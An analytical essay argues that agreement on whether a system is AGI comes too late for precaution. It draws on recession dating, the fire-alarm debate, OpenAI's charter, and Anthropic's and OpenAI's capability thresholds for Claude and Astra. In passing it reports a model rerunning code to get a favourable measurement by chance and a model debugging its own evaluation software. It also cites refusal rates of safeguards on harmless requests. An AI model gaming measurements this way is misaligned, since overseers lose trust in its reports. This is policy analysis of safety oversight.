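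Legg doesn't seem to expect his test to end the argument either. He guesses that within some years people will call very capable systems AGI, and the term will come to mean those systems. His example is a future "Gemini 9" that can write poetry, plan a holiday and learn a card game its user has just made up. People could agree that it was an AGI even if no one had run either stage of his test on it.

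## Why does late recognition serve description but not precaution?

Legg expects people to agree one day that some future Gemini is an AGI without having tested it properly. Historians would lose little if that happened, because they could still compare old test results and argue about whether an earlier model qualified. But the agreement would come too late to help the people who had to decide how to guard the model while its status was still disputed.

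The argument for treating the two uses differently has four steps:

1. A label for a past event does its job whenever people settle on it, and they can correct it later.
2. A precaution prevents only harm that would have happened after it was in place.
3. If people agree on a system's level only after wide use, a precaution that waits for their agreement starts after wide use.
4. Such a precaution therefore prevents none of the harm from the use that produced the agreement.

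The Smithsonian's mistaken claim about Langley's aeroplane illustrates the first step. The museum took 28 years to withdraw the claim, which was unfair to the Wrights, but the withdrawal corrected the record and the mistake had endangered nobody.

The third step is the most open to challenge because it is conditional, and a good team of testers might settle some questions about a system's level before release. The argument also applies only to precautions that wait for agreement, so a developer that acts on its own evidence, or merely on a suspicion, avoids the problem.

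A year of wide use without a disaster is reassuring, but people had to take the risk to get that reassurance, and the precaution was supposed to cover that year too. The year is also weaker evidence than it feels, because a system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month would still have an 89% chance of causing none in its first year.

### A simple timeline

Suppose a developer releases a system at month 0, experts agree on its level at month 12, and safeguards take three months to build. If the developer waits for the agreement before starting work on the safeguards, the public goes without them for 15 months. The table compares this with starting earlier. Its last column uses the same invented 1% monthly risk and assumes that the safeguards remove it completely.

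| When work on safeguards starts | Safeguards ready | Months of exposure | Chance of a disaster before they are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| three months before release | month 0 | 0 | 0% |
| at release | month 3 | 3 | 3.0% |
| at month 6, on partial evidence | month 9 | 9 | 8.6% |
| at month 12, on agreement | month 15 | 15 | 14.0% |

Work on the safeguards starts 12 months into the 15-month period. Starting at release would save that year, whereas building the safeguards twice as fast would save only six weeks.

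The timeline leaves out two things that make the delay worse. Developers use their models internally before release, so if staff had used this one for two months, any risk from internal use would have lasted 17 months. And if the company releases a new model every three months, the sixth will come out just as the safeguards designed for the first are ready, and that model may need different ones.

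### How economists date recessions

Recessions are a useful analogy because economists also recognise them late and governments also have to act early. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates the start and end of each recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) put the start of a recession in December 2007, almost a year earlier. NBER's earlier *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed March 2001 as the most recent peak in economic activity.

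By December 2008 the damage was plain. Employment had fallen every month so far that year, and The Washington Times (2008) reported a loss of nearly 1.2 million jobs over the first ten months.

The committee had good reasons to be slow. It defines a recession as a significant decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months, so it can't identify one in the first weeks, however severe it is. The figures may also be revised, and the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) explains that an announcement can come a year or more after the event. Using a popular alternative definition, two quarters in a row of falling gross domestic product, would have taken even longer, because the economy had not yet met it.

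A year's delay does no harm to economic history, but policymakers had to act sooner. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, and Congress approved payments to households in February 2008. Neither step prevented a severe recession, but both would have come much later if policymakers had waited for the committee.

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule that would start such payments automatically. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months:

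signal = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months

If the difference is at least 0.5 percentage points, the rule indicates that a recession has probably begun. People need to agree only on the unemployment rate to use it. The rule gives a signal with the data for February 2008, as later revised, about nine months before the committee's announcement.

In the summer of 2024 the rule signalled a recession, but many economists doubted it. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July. The average, 4.13%, was 0.53 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous year, 3.60%. Sahm herself did not think a recession had started. Part of the increase came from people entering the labour force, including immigrants, and a growing supply of workers can raise unemployment without the layoffs that usually accompany a recession.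 The economy kept growing that year.

An early signal will sometimes be wrong, so whether to act on one depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending money a year late to households that need it is worse than wasting some on households that don't. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers delaying a model that may be safe.

The analogy doesn't extend to calibration. Sahm could check her half-point threshold against many past recessions, which the committee had dated in hindsight, but nobody has a list of past AGI arrivals. Even if everyone eventually agreed about GPT-6 Astra, a single case wouldn't be enough to calibrate a rule with much confidence.

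### The fire alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) against relying on some event to bring people to agree in time. He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported the smoke.

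Yudkowsky explains that nobody wants to look frightened, so everybody acts calm and takes other people's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm changes this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door.

He predicted that no development in AI would do the same. One reason is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, but they achieved it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less, so they will probably think a breakthrough is far away until they read that it has happened.

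Another reason is that people can explain away any impressive result, as they did with Deep Blue's win at chess. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the impressive tasks machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* uses a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. The medal would have worked as an alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not, so when models won gold medals, experts kept arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

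Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no alarm "that is not an actual running AGI", which allowed that a running AGI might serve as one. The dispute over Astra suggests that even this may have been too optimistic. If Astra is an AGI, running it was not enough to make people agree. If it isn't, his prediction has held so far, but an alarm that sounds only once AGI is running leaves no time to prepare for it.

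Yudkowsky also offered a test for people who hesitate. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, yet feel too uncertain to support a precaution. He asks them to imagine that everyone else gave the same 50% and thought the precaution was right at that probability. If they would then support it comfortably, he concludes that their uncertainty was never really about the timing of AGI.

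This is a good way to notice embarrassment, but it can also detect a more reasonable motive. A company may lose customers to a rival if it slows down alone, but not if everyone else slows down too. Its directors could therefore support a precaution in the imagined case and oppose it in the real one even if they had no fear of looking foolish.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects its account of how people escape danger. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though there was an alarm as well as smoke. She thinks alarms help mainly in other ways, such as waking people who are asleep, giving a cautious person something objective to point to, or letting an authority order everybody out.

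In her view, concern about a danger usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She gives the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, others opposed them, and the concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

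COVID-19, the *Challenger* disaster and Chernobyl show that concern can build up too slowly, which matters more if a disaster would be irreversible. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, thought these cases refuted her, but they don't refute her claim that concern builds up, since she expects people to be less cautious than they should be.

The autumn of 2026 fits Grace's picture fairly well. People did not agree that AGI had arrived, but those building it grew more concerned. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits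 on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their proposal would require safeguards before each step up in capability. These statements don't depend on whether Astra is an AGI, but they are not yet precautions, because safeguards protect people only once someone has built them.

Grace and Yudkowsky both reject waiting for a moment of agreement. Grace also suggests that people can build fire alarms before there is any smoke. Someone who writes a cautious rule years in advance doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow it can say they are only following the rule. An institution can also commit itself in advance, much as a person might promise to leave if the alarm rings.

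### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made such a commitment in its 2018 charter. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

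Unlike retrospective recognition, the trigger relies on a forecast, so OpenAI could in principle act before the other project succeeded. The warning might still be short. If the chance of success is the same every month, a project with a 50% chance of succeeding within two years has about a 29% chance of succeeding in the first year.

The promise does not specify who makes the forecast, what evidence they need, or who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious. It also relies on the charter's definition of AGI, which is hard to apply to an existing system and harder to apply to one that a competitor has not finished. OpenAI would not fully control the trigger even if it wanted the promise to work, because a forecast about a rival depends on research that the rival may be keeping secret.

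OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the trigger. Someone arguing that one has could cite Legg's 2025 forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. That is close to the charter's wording but falls short of it, because even odds are not better than even, the period may be longer than two years, and Legg was forecasting that somebody would build minimal AGI, which is a lower standard than the charter's. Brockman's suggestion that Astra may be the first AGI makes the argument harder still. The promise applies only if another project is going to reach AGI first, so OpenAI would have no reason to act on it if it believed it had already built AGI.

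Recent discussion has been more about whether the promise still stands. In October 2025, while changing its corporate structure, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It requires OpenAI's for-profit arm to publish the charter, which it describes as setting out the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A comparison in the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned over the restructuring, listed the stop-and-assist promise among the commitments that survived.

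Six months later, Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, a list of the principles that guide OpenAI. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker because it names no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

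That may be right about the company's intentions, but leaving a promise out of a new document does not cancel it. Altman did not mention the charter or announce that he was replacing it, although he promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change. At best, then, OpenAI has a promise that it hasn't publicly withdrawn, but nobody is assigned to watch for the conditions that would trigger it.

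### Is hindsight useless for precaution?

Hindsight about one model can still improve the precautions for the next, and this is a large part of OpenAI's stated approach to safety. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two possibilities. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If AI improves continuously, developers can make the next system safer by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believes the second is right, so it releases models one after another and studies what happens, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

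In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses, and released larger and larger versions over about nine months. Altman now calls the worry obviously misplaced in retrospect. Such hindsight is useful because unnecessary precautions have drawbacks too, and it can show a developer which ones to relax. However, GPT-2 did little harm, and that does not show that OpenAI was wrong to worry. A precaution can be reasonable given what people knew at the time and still turn out to have been unnecessary, like wearing a seat belt on a journey without a crash.

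Very little of this learning requires agreement on an AGI level. If users discover that a model gives dangerous instructions when they phrase a request a certain way, the developer can fix the problem within days, while experts are still arguing about whether the model is Competent. The failures people find are useful for precaution almost immediately, whereas in the timeline above experts don't agree on the label until a year after release.

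Learning from the current model also works only for dangers that the next model shares. Because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, a new model might improve only slightly overall but gain a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked completely. A year of experience with the old model would not show how people might misuse that ability.

A developer can limit exposure by releasing a model in stages. In the timeline, if a million people used the system for all 15 months before the safeguards were ready, their total exposure would be 15 million person-months. Suppose instead that the developer admits 10,000 people for the first three months and 100,000 for the next three, studies what they find, and has safeguards ready before admitting everyone else at month 6. The total is then 330,000 person-months, about 2% as much.

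Staged release helps most with harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It helps less when one user could do enormous damage, unless the developer also chooses the early users carefully. It also makes rare failures harder to find, since fewer people are looking for them. And it works only while the developer can withdraw access. A company can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once people have downloaded them.

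Hindsight is more useful when harms can be reversed. The owners of the AI-run shop in San Francisco, for example, could replace the money it lost or stop using the system. For mistakes like these, trying something and correcting it afterwards is often the easiest approach, and requiring proof of safety beforehand would prevent many useful experiments. But no later correction could undo an engineered pandemic. How long a developer can safely wait for evidence therefore depends much more on the worst harm a system might plausibly cause than on its average performance.

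Late safeguards can also be worth having. If people used the system in the timeline for five years, safeguards that arrived at month 15 would cover 45 of the 60 months. That helps little if the main danger is a single catastrophe early on, but it matters for steady harms such as fraud.

AGI levels can help with precaution too, if people use them to plan instead of waiting for agreement that a system has reached one. Morris and colleagues linked their levels to risks before any system had got beyond Emerging AGI, so developers could prepare for those risks in advance. Some risks should fall as ability rises. Expert AGI, for example, should carry out tasks incorrectly less often than the levels below it. Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system gains abilities matters, because one that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

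The most practical suggestion in "Levels of AGI" is to treat ability and autonomy separately. The paper describes six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. A more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. An operator who can't tell whether a system's ability is Expert or Exceptional can use it as a consultant, which acts only when a person asks it to, and give it more freedom as the evidence improves. The operator would lose some convenience if the system turned out to be safe, but wouldn't have to determine its ability level before using it. This protects better against mistakes the system might make by itself than against deliberate misuse, since a malicious person can also ask a consultant for advice.

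## How do safety rules act before there is agreement?

An operator can limit a system's autonomy without settling its capability level, and developers' safety policies apply the same idea to particular dangers. Such a policy describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability, and a named person or committee decides, without needing anyone else's agreement, whether the model has reached the risk tier that requires safeguards. The more cautious policies require the safeguards even when the tests are inconclusive.

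### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It admitted in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was such a model.

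Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's work on a dangerous task. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, the group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

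Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but the trial was too small to show that it was safely under. If the group without Claude had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have reached 2.8. If each average could be off by 13 points either way, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test counted in favour of safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same family, had a ratio of only 1.70, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

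Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether the tests supported the decision on Opus 4. The trial alone is weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. But the rule required Anthropic to act unless it could confidently reject that possibility.

Some of the new safeguards dealt with misuse. Separate AI systems called classifiers read requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of information about weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders who found ways around them. Other safeguards protected the model's weights from theft, for example by limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers, so that a file as large as the weights would be slow to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began this work before it needed the protections because it expected a model soon after Claude Sonnet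 3.7 to require ASL-3, so they were ready on the day of release.

A rule like this works only if somebody runs the tests. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for the other six companies it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High tier and a Critical tier, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

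- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a view it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It confirmed the classification 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days after that. The system card also classifies Astra as Critical.

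Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model partly remembered the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

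OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and they supervised without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are not strong evidence of inability, since the 95% interval for Astra's success rate on such challenges extends up to 41%. Still, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so somebody could reasonably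 argue that Astra fell short of the definition. OpenAI had started strengthening its safeguards as soon as it could not rule the tier out, so they did not depend on settling that question.

The company placed the same model in different tiers for different dangers.

| Danger | Astra's tier | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system |
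| Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution | above the guideline score on three of four tests |
| Speeding up AI research | below High | fixed 78% of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which was under the guideline |

Several of the biology guidelines are expressed as percentiles of skilled people's performance. On a set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged about 22%, the 80th-percentile expert scored about 31%, and Astra scored 56%. Percentiles are easier to interpret here than on a scale of general capability because the tasks are narrow and it is fairly clear who belongs in the comparison group.

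On another biology test, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63%, below the guideline of 80%, but it refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, in case the model could have answered correctly, and this raised the score to 90%. This method is sensible for a safety test, but it would inflate the model's score in a comparison with people.

### One model, two questions

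OpenAI decided on Astra's cybersecurity tier before release, but people still disagreed three months later about whether Astra is an AGI. The tier concerns one kind of ability, so nobody had to decide whether excellent hacking skills make up for poor memory. Gary Marcus and Jensen Huang could both accept that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

For this tier, OpenAI's leadership decided whether the safeguards were sufficient for launch, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The leadership had the authority to decide without agreement among security experts worldwide, some of whom might have given Irregular's results more weight.

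OpenAI's classification is more credible than its president's remarks about AGI because it led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict what most customers could do with the model. OpenAI may have gained some publicity from describing its product as dangerously capable, but probably not enough to explain the delay. A company that finds its model to be below a tier can release it sooner, so outsiders have more reason to check those findings.

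### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of its own employees when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. In early 2026, its policy defined this threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests. In one, it made a program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic had judged a 300-fold improvement equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Because the tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic asked its technical staff whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It asked a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

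| Answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| it already could replace one | 2 | 1 |
| likely within three months (for Mythos, a 50% chance) | 3 | 4 |
| neither | 11 | 13 |
| **People asked** | **16** | **18** |

After the first survey, Anthropic contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that the final result was 0 out of 16. Anthropic called its argument that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and the chief executive decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

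METR reviewed the argument for Anthropic and found that the survey provided little evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes several objections:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen it, and a 45% chance is far from reassuring.
- The survey told people that it would help to decide whether the model had reached the higher tier, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Both may have encouraged low answers.
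- Anthropic questioned only those whose answers implied high risk. One of the five never directly withdrew that answer, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16, with one unclear.
- AI might greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher.

METR also considered 16 people too few. Even if none of the 16 really disagreed, about one in five of the wider staff could still disagree.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He considered other companies' systems worse (Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic had disclosed this and judged the risk to be small.

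METR nevertheless accepted that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR relied on its own tests and on months of wide use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Some of the best evidence for Anthropic's decision therefore came from use after the decision was made.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not hold follow-up conversations. It described the survey as consistent with the model not being a replacement for a junior researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that the results needed to rule out that the model could be one. The survey also may not have measured capability well. Before any follow-up, 31% of those asked gave one of the two higher answers for Opus 4.6 and 28% did for Mythos, a much more capable model. The samples were small and the wording differed, but a good measure should probably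 have shown the improvement.

Anthropic's final decision on Mythos depended mainly on what the company called a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. To support this judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model kept rerunning the same code to try to get a favorable measurement by chance. These examples help outsiders understand the judgment, but Anthropic chose them, so they cannot show how often the model works well.

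A vague threshold does less damage if the company acts as though the model might have reached it. Opus 4.6 already had the security that AI R&D-4 required. Anthropic also published a report, to the standard the higher tier required, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The survey's result mattered less because these safeguards didn't depend on it.

### The policies in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (version 3.0) and made a smaller update in April. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed listed thresholds, but it now uses the term "AI Safety Levels" only for groups of safeguards, not for the thresholds. The policy gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic sets out in regular Risk Reports. Version 3.0 also dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

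The threshold for automated research changed too. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing one junior employee. A separate category covers models with enough access and independence to do serious damage if they pursue the wrong goals, and Anthropic believes several of its past models would fall into it.

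These changes make the policy rely more on judgment. An overall assessment can consider dangers that fit no threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken its own rule. Anthropic still applies safeguards under uncertainty. In September 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

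Like a list of tasks, a list of dangers can be incomplete. Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The company still limited the release to a small number of partners, and said its policy had not required this. OpenAI's policy did list cyberattacks, so Astra's similar abilities triggered a tier.

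Thresholds can also change after the first results come in. In a trial of virology protocols, Anthropic originally treated fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which a model is less likely to reach. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the conclusion about that model, but it could affect the conclusion about a later one.

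### Laws that do not mention AGI

Two American states have passed laws on advanced AI without defining AGI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach, with the same revenue figure.

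A company can check both numbers without testing a model. Before training begins, it knows how much computing it plans to use, and SB 53 covers developers once they start training a large enough model. The law can therefore apply before the model has any abilities to disagree about.

However, neither computing nor revenue measures danger. A company might build a dangerous model with little revenue, or with less computing if it is more efficient. The laws partly make up for this by separating who must act from what they must guard against. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and they set the detailed capability thresholds themselves.

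The rules also define harms by their size rather than by the intelligence of the system that causes them. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses similar figures.

### What a false alarm costs

If Opus 4 could not in fact help a novice build a weapon, its safeguards did not prevent any such help, but the classifiers still used extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate, and OpenAI described the computing needed to monitor Astra as significant, but neither company gave a figure.

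Refusals are easier to measure. The nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of harmful biology requests, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, Astra would refuse about 570 harmless requests for every harmful one it refused. Everyday questions may cause fewer mistaken refusals than SecureBio's test questions, but when harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly refuses harmless ones.

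Safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. Security staff often build a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed only 2.4% of such tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

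A false alarm may only lead a developer to adopt safeguards earlier than necessary. Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 5. If Opus 4 did not need them, the company had adopted them too early, but it also had time to improve them before a more capable model arrived. Starting early is less useful if no later model needs the safeguard. Anthropic reserved the right to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

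Whether acting early is worthwhile depends on both the probability and the size of a disaster. If safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a share *e* of a harm *H*, they are worthwhile when the chance of that harm without them exceeds *C* / (*e* × *H*). Safeguards that cost $20 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion harm are worthwhile if the chance is above 4%. For a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 0.04%. Programmes such as Daybreak Blue lower the threshold further by reducing the cost to legitimate users, provided that they don't also let attackers in.
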